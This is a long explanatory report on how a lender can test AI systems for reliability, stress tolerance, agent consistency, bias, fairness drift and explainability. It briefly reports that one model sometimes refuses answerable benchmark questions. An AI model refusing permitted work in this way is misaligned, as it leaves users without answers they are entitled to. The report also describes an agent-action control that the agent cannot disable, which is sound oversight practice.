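| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Models that score 96% to 98% on a single try average only 86% when they have to be right every time. Models with similar single-try scores can also differ widely under stricter scoring. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score, partly because it sometimes refuses to answer, which the researchers count as a failure.

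GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right 92.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, that figure would be only 70%, so its errors are clustered. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

The errors clustered on particular questions much more than on whole families. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model, had failures on just one question. A tester who tried only one of the four versions would miss such a fault three times out of four, so the lender has good reason to test several versions of each important question.

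Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers; the models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If the lender uses a model to read photographed payslips, it should test that task especially thoroughly.

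The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the 86% does not estimate how models perform in everyday work. It also does not show that people are more consistent, because nobody tested people on repeated tries or on the variants. The human testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

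### Breaking the system on purpose

To test the whole system, the lender needs a copy it can overload and break without harming customers. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* requires public agencies to run load tests, fault injection and extended stress tests.

A stress test raises the load until the service fails. If the lender receives 60 applications in its busiest hour, it might try 120 and then 300. It records the response times, the share of applications that fail, and the load at which the service breaks down. It should also check that identical applications get the same decisions as in a quiet hour, because overloaded software may stop waiting for the credit bureau and fill in a default value, which keeps response times short but can produce wrong decisions.

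An endurance run keeps up an ordinary load for days or weeks to reveal faults that build up slowly, such as a log file that eventually fills the disk. A suitable measure is the number of failures per 10,000 applications, because a count alone is hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues show this with records of self-driving cars on trial in California. The cars of four companies dropped out of autonomous mode 479 times between December 2017 and November 2019, and the companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile.

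In fault injection, testers cause a specific failure and observe the effects. The lender could make the credit bureau's feed time out, return an error message, or report every applicant's debts as zero. Most software will detect the first two. The third is more dangerous because every application still looks normal. For each fault, the lender records whether the system detected it, how long that took, and how many decisions went out in the meantime. A list of the missed faults is more useful than the detection rate, which would be 85% if the system caught 17 of 20 injected faults.

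Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents by injecting faults, such as failed logins and broken tools, with a probability of 20%. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rewording the instructions tended to do more harm than breaking the tools. They caution that they tried only some of the changes an agent might meet, so the faults may have been too easy to handle.

The chatbot runs on a supplier's model, which adds another point of failure. The lender can simulate losing that model by blocking the connection for an hour, first in the copy and later in the live service at a quiet time. It measures how many customers still get a correct answer and how long the switch to a substitute takes. The obvious substitute is a model from another supplier, which should pass the same tests beforehand. This protects the lender better against outages than against wrong answers, since models from different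 companies often fail on the same question. In one family of questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The lender could instead use prewritten explanations for the most common reasons for refusal, which are less helpful to customers but avoid these shared errors.

A supplier may also withdraw a model permanently. In that case the lender needs to know how many days it would take to choose, test and install a replacement, and whether its contract guarantees at least that much notice.

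If the loan model is unavailable, staff have to decide applications by hand. About 330 arrive each day. If one employee can decide 25 a day, the lender would need 14 people to keep up. With four trained people, it could decide 100 a day, and the backlog would grow by 230 a day. Only a drill can show whether 25 a day is realistic and how many mistakes people make at that speed. Employees who have spent a year reviewing the model's decisions may be out of practice at deciding applications themselves.

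The last test is recovery. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often rolling back to an earlier version succeeds. Suppose that in a drill the lender takes two hours to notice a fault, 20 minutes to stop automatic decisions, and another three hours and 40 minutes to restore the service. At about 14 applications an hour, the fault affects roughly 33 decisions. If the lender could not stop the model before repairing it, the fault would affect about 84 decisions over the full six hours.

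Restoring an earlier version of the model fixes the fault only if the new version caused it. If the credit bureau has changed its format, the old model will read the same false zeros. The lender should therefore run a fixed set of applications through the whole restored system and compare the results with those from before the fault. It also has to find the 33 applicants and decide their cases again, so the drill should include a check that the records identify them.

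### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can make a mistake at any step of a task. If a lending agent takes 20 steps to process an application and gets each one right 99% of the time, it would get about 18% of applications wrong, assuming errors are independent. The real figure could be lower, because an agent can notice and correct a mistake, or higher, because a wrong income in the third step can affect everything after it. Testers have to run complete tasks to measure the actual failure rate.

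The same problem affects safety checks. Suppose one agent overlooks 5% of faulty payslips, and a second agent that checks its work also overlooks 5%. If their errors were independent, only 0.25% of faulty payslips would get through both. If both agents run on the same language model, they may overlook the same payslips, and the figure could be as high as 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent.

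Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each model five times on each task. To measure consistency, they took a model's success rate p on each task, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged the results. A model that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1 on a task, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. A model that always fails also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

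No model was very consistent. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, especially on the research tasks. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each kind of task. The lender should therefore measure its own agent, and can use the same formula.

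Agents also change things as they work. If the connection drops just after an agent pays out a loan, the agent may retry and pay twice. The lender can test for this by interrupting the agent after each step, restarting it, and checking the accounts as well as the final message. In the airline tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

A pass mark for an agent has to take into account how the agent fails. An agent that stops and asks for help has not completed the task, but it has failed safely. Pan and colleagues recommend that a separate control check every action before it takes effect, and that the agent be unable to switch this control off. The lender can then measure how many forbidden actions the control blocks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe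 in the other 1% would otherwise score well.

An agent must be more consistent when no one checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could still save time for an employee who reviews every loan, but it should not approve loans on its own.

### Which conditions should the tests cover?

A general objection to all such tests is that real conditions vary endlessly, while any list of disturbances is finite. Ten disturbances that can each be present or absent already combine in 1,024 ways, and the next failure may come from an eleventh that nobody thought of. On this view, passing a test is weak evidence that a model will be resilient in real conditions.

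The best reply is to make narrower claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as something a system has only under stated conditions. A claim should specify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the disturbance and the pass mark. The lender might claim that its model ranks at least 75% of pairs correctly on car loans of up to £15,000, with up to 30% of incomes missing. Testers can check that claim by using experimental designs that vary several factors at once within the stated range, and by concentrating on the conditions where failure is most likely or most harmful.

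This reply works only if the lender notices when it has left the range. In a recession, every application might fall within the stated limits on income and loan size while the model's estimates become badly wrong. The range should therefore include conditions that don't appear on the application form, such as interest rates and unemployment. The lender will still leave something out, but recovery drills help because they prepare it to stop automatic approvals and switch to manual work without having foreseen the cause, provided that somebody detects the failure. The objection therefore rules out a general claim that a model "is robust", but not a narrow claim backed by a tested way to stop and recover.

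Owotogbe and colleagues also tried to establish what every robustness audit should include. They drew 43 requirements from 74 academic studies. Examples include defining the scope of the claim, checking the quality of the test data, and reassessing the system after changes. In July and August 2026, they asked people who work with AI to rate their agreement with each requirement on a five-point scale. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Agreement with individual requirements ranged from 72%, for deciding whom to involve based on risk, to 88%, for tools that fit the existing infrastructure.

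Most of the 128 respondents were not experienced auditors. The researchers invited 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 8.3% responded. Of the respondents they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, about four in five had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in robustness audits or assessments. Two of them pointed out that the list omitted models and services from outside suppliers. The researchers added a 44th requirement to cover these, but nobody has rated it.

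High agreement doesn't show that audits which meet the requirements find more faults, or that two auditors who followed them would reach the same conclusion. The researchers acknowledge both limits. It was also easy for respondents to agree that an audit should be thorough, because they did not have to choose between requirements. A lender with a small budget can therefore use the list to look for omissions but will learn little about what to do first.

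The Industrial AI Robustness Card by Windmann and colleagues is a more practical aid, a short template for models that work on industrial measurements taken over time. The developer fills in the model's version and intended use, the data, the operating range, the test results and the known limitations. A catalogue of scenarios lists the disturbances to test. These preferably come from real events, such as a bad production batch, with simulated sensor faults used where real examples are scarce. For each scenario, the developer reports accuracy and how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, and compares both with the results on ordinary data.

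The researchers tried the card on a model that predicts the concentration of penicillin in a fermentation tank. The model would reduce the need for slow laboratory tests. They used simulated data, so the trial shows that a team can fill in the card but not that the card prevents failures in a factory. Most of the work went into organising the data and scenarios. After that, software could produce the card fairly easily, which makes it suitable for repeated tests. The card covers only the model, so a lender that adapted it would have to add the results of its system tests, including how long it takes to stop automatic decisions and how many applications its staff can handle by hand.

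## How is bias tested?

A system that copes well with bad data and outages can still treat one group of people worse than another. To check for this, the lender compares the system's decisions for group A and group B. It can compare them in several ways, which sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. Only an unjustified difference counts as bias, so a gap in the figures is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

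### The main measures

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the lender approves. The impact ratio compares two selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

At release, the lender approves 4,000 of 8,000 applicants in group A (50%) and 900 of 2,000 in group B (45%), so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.90. A year later, it approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, and the ratio has fallen to 0.76.

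The usual pass mark comes from US hiring guidelines. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. By this measure, the lender would pass at release and fail a year later. But the rule covers employment, and Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that US credit law does not adopt it, so for a lender it is only a rule of thumb.

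US agencies have also become less willing to act on unequal results alone. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, discussed how to assess AI hiring tools for adverse impact. The agency has since moved to withdraw decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (August 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was retreating too. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively make companies make decisions based on race.

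Whatever its legal standing, the ratio can mislead. If the lender approved 98% of group A and 95% of group B, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.97, although people in group B would be two and a half times as likely to be turned down. The ratio also ignores whether the lender's decisions were right. For that, the lender has to know who would have repaid. Suppose it somehow did, and the second year's figures looked like this:

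| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 3,750 | 700 |
| Would repay, declined | 1,250 | 300 |
| Would default, approved | 250 | 60 |
| Would default, declined | 2,750 | 940 |

(Defaults are far more common here than in the earlier drift example, which makes the gaps easier to see.) Four more measures are now available.

- **True-positive rate:** approved repayers ÷ all repayers. This is 75% in group A (3,750 of 5,000) and 70% in group B (700 of 1,000). Researchers call equality on this measure equal opportunity.
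- **False-positive rate:** approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters, which is 8.3% in group A and 6% in group B. If both this rate and the true-positive rate match across groups, the model has equal error rates, or "equalised odds".
- **Predictive value:** approved repayers ÷ all approved applicants, here 93.8% and 92.1%.
- **Calibration:** whether an estimate means the same thing in both groups. Among applicants with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10% should default in group A and about 10% in group B.

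So the lender fails the four-fifths rule, although its true-positive rates differ by only five points. If it approved group B's repayers and defaulters at the same rates as group A's, it would still approve only 41.7% of group B. About 8.3 points of the 12-point gap in approval rates therefore reflect group B's smaller share of repayers. The other 3.7 points reflect less favourable decisions about group B applicants than about group A applicants with the same eventual outcome.

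A calibrated model can still produce very different outcomes for two groups. A model that gave everybody in group A a risk of 37.5% and everybody in group B a risk of 50% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, because those are the two groups' default rates. With a cut-off of 40%, the lender would then approve all of group A and none of group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that calibration also does not guarantee equal predictive values. If most approved applicants in group B have estimated risks just below the cut-off and most in group A have risks far below it, a larger share of group B's approved loans will default, even though every estimate is right.

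A model can have small gaps between groups and still be inaccurate. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on a mock credit-risk model. On the two measures chosen, the gaps between genders ranged from 0.6 to 4 percentage points. But the model was right only 50% of the time, so those gaps give a lender little reason to trust it.

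### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derived an equation that explains the conflict. In the lender's terms, with p as the share of a group's applicants who would repay:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × true-positive rate

Group A has 5,000 repayers, and the lender approves 75% of them, or 3,750. A predictive value of 93.75% means that the lender approves one defaulter for every 15 repayers, or 250 defaulters. That is 8.3% of group A's 3,000 defaulters.

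If group B has the same true-positive rate and predictive value, the lender approves 750 of its 1,000 repayers and, again, one defaulter for every 15 repayers approved, or 50 in all. But group B has 1,000 defaulters, so its false-positive rate is 5%. To raise that to 8.3%, the lender would have to approve another 33 defaulters, and then only 90% of the group B applicants it approved would repay. The lender can match any two of these three measures, but the third will differ because the groups' repayment rates, or base rates, differ. The selection rates don't match in either case.

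Two tests for bias gave different results for COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both findings. Because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also have met ProPublica's.

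Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions, which are calibration in each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and equal average scores across groups for those who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration also conflict when base rates differ.

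*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets that found many models approximately fair on several measures at once, and concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. Kleinberg and colleagues, however, proved that their conditions can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of the two special cases. I think these results are compatible, since much depends on what counts as approximate.

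In the lender's example, matching the true-positive rates and predictive values leaves a 3.3-point gap in the false-positive rates, which some lenders would accept. The gap would be smaller if the base rates were more similar.

The base rates themselves need scrutiny. For COMPAS, reoffending means a new arrest, which depends partly on where the police look. If the lender has charged group B higher interest, that may have caused some of the group's defaults.

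*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the decision about which measure to put first a policy choice. The lender can't settle it mathematically. It should put the true-positive rate first if it worries most about creditworthy people losing access to loans, and the false-positive rate first if it worries more about lending to people who can't repay. It should choose before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever measure looks best. NIST's *Measure*, part of its playbook, recommends also recording the measures an organisation considered and didn't use.

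### Missing outcomes and small samples

The lender can calculate the impact ratio at the end of every month, but it can't calculate the true-positive rate directly, because it never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid. In group B it sees only 700 repaid loans and 60 defaults. The group's true-positive rate could be anywhere from 36%, if all 1,240 declined applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

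Approving 100 of those declined applicants at random would narrow the range. About 24 would repay, giving an estimated true-positive rate near 70%, with a margin of error from roughly 63% to 78%. But about 76 would default, which is expensive for the lender and bad for the borrowers. Approving only applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off is cheaper, but these applicants repay more often than others who were declined, so the lender would underestimate its true-positive rate.

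Even the impact ratio needs enough data. With a full month's 10,000 applications, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a measured gap) is about 1.2 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is about ten standard errors and can't plausibly be chance. In a sample of 160 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, the standard error is 8.6 points, so the same gap is 1.4 standard errors and could plausibly be chance.

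In that small sample, one decision can change the test result. If the lender approves 80 people in group A, the ratio is 0.75 with 15 approvals in group B and 0.80 with 16. Even if the true ratio were still 0.90, the measured ratio would fall below 0.80 in about a quarter of samples this size.

A large sample can reveal a real difference that still passes the four-fifths rule. The five-point gap at release passed the rule, but it was already four standard errors in a month's data, so the lender should have looked for the cause then.

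### When the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group

Often the lender won't know each applicant's group, and data protection law may prevent it from collecting sensitive characteristics, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. Leaving the characteristic out of the model doesn't rule out bias, because a postcode or first name can carry much of the same information.

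Where the law permits, the lender could ask applicants to state their group voluntarily and keep the answers from the staff who decide loans, though people who answer may differ from those who don't. The lender could also infer group membership from surnames and postcodes, but errors in the inference distort the result. Suppose the method correctly labels 80% of group B and wrongly places 5% of group A in group B. The people labelled as group B are then 1,600 real members and 400 members of group A. Their approval rate is 40.4%, against 49.4% for everyone else. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.82, so the lender would pass the four-fifths rule because of labelling errors.

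A tester who knows how often a method assigns people to the wrong group can calculate the true approval rate for each group. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to approval, which may be false. A method based on postcodes might mainly identify members of group B who live in poor districts, and so exaggerate the gap in approval rates.

### Combined groups

Tests of one characteristic at a time can miss bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose that, in the lender's figures at release, half of each group is under 40. The lender approves 50% of group A at any age, but in group B it approves only 33% of younger people and 57% of older people. The impact ratio is 0.90 by group and 0.91 by age, so the lender passes both tests. Yet within group B, the approval rate for younger people is only 0.58 times the rate for older people. *The Pokémon Theorem* cites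 earlier work proving that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others.

Testing every combination can make a fair model look biased. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations, some with very few applicants. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender should expect three false alarms.

Tiny groups can badly distort a measure of bias. One dataset of criminal defendants in Narla's results had seven Asian people and one Native American among its 1,235 test records. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between groups was 100 percentage points with those two groups included and 29.6 points without them. Narla's check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 records, but even with 30 people the standard error of an approval rate near 50% is about nine percentage points. The lender can pool several months of data for small groups, or have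 someone read their cases individually. It shouldn't drop these groups, because then nobody would be checking how it treats them.

### Tests for language models

Testers usually check a language model for bias by writing two prompts that differ only in a name or a stated group and comparing the answers. This paired-prompt test is another metamorphic test, since the change shouldn't affect the result. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) describe the same method for other models, with swaps of names or postcodes, and consider it direct causal evidence because the tester changes nothing else.

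Suppose the lender tests a language model for sorting written applications by giving it 1,000 of them twice, once with a name typical of each group. The model makes the same recommendation both times for 960 applications, recommends approval only with the group A name for 28, and only with the group B name for 12. The net gap is 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.5 standard errors. If the two groups had separate applications, a gap that small would be less than one standard error, because differences between applicants would add random variation.

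Because a language model's answers vary, the tester should also run each application twice with the same name. If 30 recommendations still change, most of the 40 differences are probably noise, and the evidence of bias is their uneven split, 28 to 12. The tester should use many names for each group, since a name can also suggest age, class or region.

Open-ended answers have no approval rate to compare, so the tester has to decide what counts as worse treatment. For letters that explain a refusal, the lender could check whether each letter gives the right reason, mentions the right to a review and suggests a realistic next step. Graders should not see the name, especially if the grader is a language model, because it may share the bias. Maghool and Ceravolo give a hypothetical case in which a model offers more cautious financial advice to someone from a poor postcode. A grader who read only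 that answer might find it sensible, and would see the problem only by comparing it with the answer for another postcode.

Ready-made benchmarks are cheaper. StereoSet checks whether a model favors stereotyped completions of a text, and CrowS-Pairs checks whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a near-identical one. Maghool and Ceravolo place benchmarks on the second-lowest of five levels of evidence about real use, below realistic trials and continuous monitoring. They warn that developers can tune a model to a benchmark without reducing its bias. Their ranking is a conceptual proposal with no new data, so it doesn't show how well any test predicts what customers experience.

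Results from paired prompts probably don't match how a model treats real customers, because each pair tests only the signal that the tester changed. Real customers rarely state their group. They reveal it, if at all, through dialect, spelling or the details of their lives, and they may ask different questions.

Unequal treatment can also arise outside the model. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes a study in which a gender-neutral job advertisement reached fewer women because advertising to women cost more. A test that swapped "he" for "she" in the advertisement would not have revealed this. Liu also cites a study in which Airbnb's pricing algorithm narrowed the revenue gap between the white and black hosts who used it, but the gap between all white and black hosts widened because fewer black hosts adopted it.

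The lender should therefore compare the paired tests with its live records. If the chatbot mentions the right to a review equally often to both groups in the tests, but less often to group B in real conversations, the test prompts don't cover something that affects its answers in practice. Similarly, a loan decision model may pass every name-swap test and still produce an impact ratio of 0.76 because it relies on income, debts and postcodes.

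### How fairness changes over time

The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is an example of fairness drift, a change over time in how a model's results differ between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied it in 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated another when its estimates drifted for patients as a whole.

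In the unchanged versions, the accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for black patients than for white ones. Race-based gaps in the readmission model stayed stable although its overall performance declined, so an overall decline does not reliably show that a model has become less fair.

Updates brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to near its original size for readmission, only slowed its growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia. They improved the pneumonia model for both black and white patients without closing the gap between them.

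Calibration sometimes moved the other way. The unchanged pneumonia model became fairer by this measure only because its calibration worsened for men while staying stable for women. Updates helped men more than women and left a larger calibration gap than in the unchanged model, probably because men made up 91% of patients and the updates were aimed at the whole population. The study was exploratory and compared only black with white patients and women with men, because other groups were too small.

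A model's fairness can also change while its outputs stay the same. Liu studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assigns each home a value for tax purposes and keeps it for three years. Cheaper homes had long received values that were too high relative to their sale prices, so their owners paid too much tax. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 27% lower for a home worth twice as much as another. Prices of cheaper homes then rose faster, and the difference shrank to about 23% while the 2017 values were still in force.

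The county introduced the same machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. It removed about half of the relative overvaluation of cheaper homes in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs. There, the market had already corrected part of the problem, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new values in those neighbourhoods were too high. A test in only one area would have missed this difference. The Chicago result is also statistically uncertain, with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08 under Liu's preferred method, depending on the specification.

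Credit models may have similar problems. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that racial gaps in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points over the test years, and gaps in true-positive rates from 1 to 8. The shifts were largest in a simulated recession. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the average selection gap by 2.6 points without making the model worse at ranking applicants. However, a simulated recession may be easier to correct for than a real one.

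Maghool and Ceravolo recommend recalculating fairness measures regularly on recent data and watching for decay in between. Liu argues that audits should be timed to changes in the market, unlike New York City's bias audits, which take place yearly. The lender can do both by keeping its quarterly comparison of the two groups and repeating it after events that affect them differently, such as factory closures in a town where many members of group B live.

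Between tests, the lender could use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses from month to month. Narla's version counts only the part of the selection gap above 11 percentage points and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. If the lender's gap grew evenly from 5 to 12 points over the year, this version would not raise an alarm. If the lender instead counted any part of the gap more than one point above its level at release, the alarm would come in the eighth month. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated drift, and the lender would have to check how often its own settings cause false alarms.

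### After a failed test

When the ratio falls to 0.76, the lender should first check the number of applicants, the group labels, and whether one unusual branch or month explains the result. Then it should find out what changed. It can compare members of both groups with similar incomes, debts and repayment histories, and rerun the release version of the model on this year's applications. If the old version also approves 38% of group B, the applicants have probably changed. If it approves 45%, the cause is more likely a later change to the model.

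It could then remove the gap by setting a separate cut-off for group B. This can be unlawful in itself, because it treats people differently by group, and it moves the other measures too. The table assumes that the lender approves the most promising declined applicants first, and that fewer of them repay as it goes further down the list:

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B, true-positive rates matched | Group B, selection rates matched |
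|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 41.5% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 8.3% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Predictive value | 93.8% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 82% |

To match the true-positive rates, the lender approves another 70 people, of whom 50 repay. The impact ratio rises to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the false-positive rates almost match as well. Predictive value drops slightly. To match the selection rates, the lender has to approve 240 more people in group B, and 120 of them default. This closes the 12-point gap in approval rates but creates a gap of almost 12 points in predictive value.

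Narla tested this kind of fix on data from fields including loans, criminal justice, health and education. A standard tool chose a separate cut-off for each group to bring their selection rates closer together. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was originally above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5. Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. Without those groups, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of 14 cases. The lender's gap of 12 points falls between these two ranges. Narla has only three cases there, all from one health survey, and the tool narrowed the gap in two of them.

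One of the loan datasets shows why the lender should look at the rates behind a ratio. A model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the fix, the ratio was 0.97, near parity. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. Some of this increase may come from the tool's different way of choosing cut-offs rather than from the fairness requirement, and Narla did not separate the two.

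Better predictions can sometimes narrow a gap without separate cut-offs. Liu attributes the gain in Chicago to a more flexible model and finer location data, which reduced the average error from 40% to 28% and helped most where the old method's errors had been largest. The lender's model might likewise underrate people in group B because it lacks their record of paying rent on time. Adding that record could raise the true-positive rate without causing the lender to approve more defaulters.

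While it looks for a remedy, the lender has to decide whether to keep using the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks when a medical tool should be paused because its fairness has changed, and leaves the question to researchers and policymakers. The lender could reasonably compromise by keeping automatic approvals and sending every refusal near the cut-off, in both groups, to staff for review. It should then test the staff's decisions in the same way, because people can be biased too.

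Before releasing a corrected model, the lender should rerun all the measures, including those for combined groups and overall accuracy, on applications it did not use to design the correction. It should also reconsider the applicants the faulty version declined, because correcting the model does not change those earlier decisions.

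## How is transparency evaluated?

The lender has to know which version of the model decided each case so that it can reconsider applicants whom a faulty version declined. Applicants who want to challenge a refusal need to know the real reason for it. Both need transparency, which is too vague to test directly, so the lender can split it into four questions and test each one. The hypothetical lender chose the pass marks below.

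| Question | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the documentation complete and true? | Compare each required item with the live system | Share of items present, and share of those that are correct | Every critical item correct, and 95% of the rest |
| Can staff trace a decision? | Reconstruct 60 past decisions, drawn at random | Share reconstructed from the records alone | All 60 |
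| Does an explanation reflect what the model did? | Change the factors it names and rerun the model | Fall in estimated risk | A clearly larger fall than from changing other factors |
| Do its readers understand it? | Question people like those who will receive it | Share who can give the reason and the next step | 80% in every group of readers |

### Checking the documents and tracing decisions

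The lender first lists what its documentation must contain, such as the model's version, its inputs, the cut-off, the dates of the training data and the latest test results. An auditor looks for each item and then checks it against the running system, without relying on the team that wrote the document. The auditor might read the cut-off from the live software's settings and compare the model file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) with the one on record.

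Suppose the list has 40 items, and the auditor finds 38 of them in the documentation, 34 of them correct. The documentation is then 95% complete and 89% accurate. Critical items have their own pass mark because an error in one, such as giving the old value of a cut-off that the lender changed in March, matters far more than a missing date. The auditor can check the name and settings of the chatbot's rented model, but probably not the supplier's description of its training data, and should mark that description as unverified. Documents mostly go out of date when somebody changes the system without updating them, so the lender should repeat this audit with every release.

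To test traceability, the lender draws 60 past decisions at random and gives the records to someone who had no part in them. That person has to find the data the model received, the version and cut-off in use that day, and any change staff made. They rerun the model and compare the result with the original decision. The test can fail because the credit bureau's data has since been overwritten, or because the log records the date of a change but not the version. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 27*, agencies test that their logs record who made each change, when, and in which version.

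If 5% of all decisions were impossible to reconstruct, the chance that a random sample of 60 contained none of them would be about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Reconstructing all 60 is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 5%, though 5% of the lender's yearly decisions would still affect 6,000 people. The chatbot needs a slightly different test because rerunning it may produce different words. The lender has to store each reply with the prompt and the model's name, and the tester checks whether staff can retrieve them.

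### How explanation methods work

A reconstructed decision shows what the model did with an application but not which parts of the application affected the result. To identify those parts, lenders often use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. In lending, it can divide the gap between a declined applicant's estimated risk and that of an approved reference applicant. Suppose the two differ only in income and debts, and the lender declines anyone with an estimated risk above 40%:

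| Income | Debts | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (reference) | £4,000 (reference) | 20% | Approve |
| £18,000 | £4,000 | 30% | Approve |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | 26% | Approve |
| £18,000 | £12,000 | 50% | Decline |

The method moves from the reference applicant to the declined one, changing one factor at a time. Changing income first adds 10 points, and then changing debts adds 20. Changing debts first adds 6 points, and then changing income adds 24. Averaging the two orders gives 17 points for income and 13 for debts, which together make up the 30-point gap. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software often estimates the average or groups related inputs.

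LIME makes many altered copies of one application, gets the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might be "each extra £1,000 of debt adds two points of risk". It describes the model only for similar applicants, and the fit can be poor. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the typical LIME formula accounted for about 55% of the variation in the model's output, and a fifth of the formulas accounted for less than half. The SHAP contributions always added up exactly, but SHAP guarantees this by design, so it is not evidence that they are stable.

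### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Applicants and staff may not think to check a believable reason for refusing a loan, such as low income, even though it can be wrong in several ways.

SHAP's result depends on the reference applicant. If the lender had used the approved applicant in the second row of the table, with an income of £18,000 and debts of £4,000, SHAP would have attributed the whole gap to debts. Both results are correct for the reference used. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) likewise notes that, in refusal notices, contributions that add up exactly do not show that the reference was suitable. SHAP also creates artificial applicants by mixing two people's data. Some of these combinations might never occur in practice, so the model's estimates for them may be unreliable.

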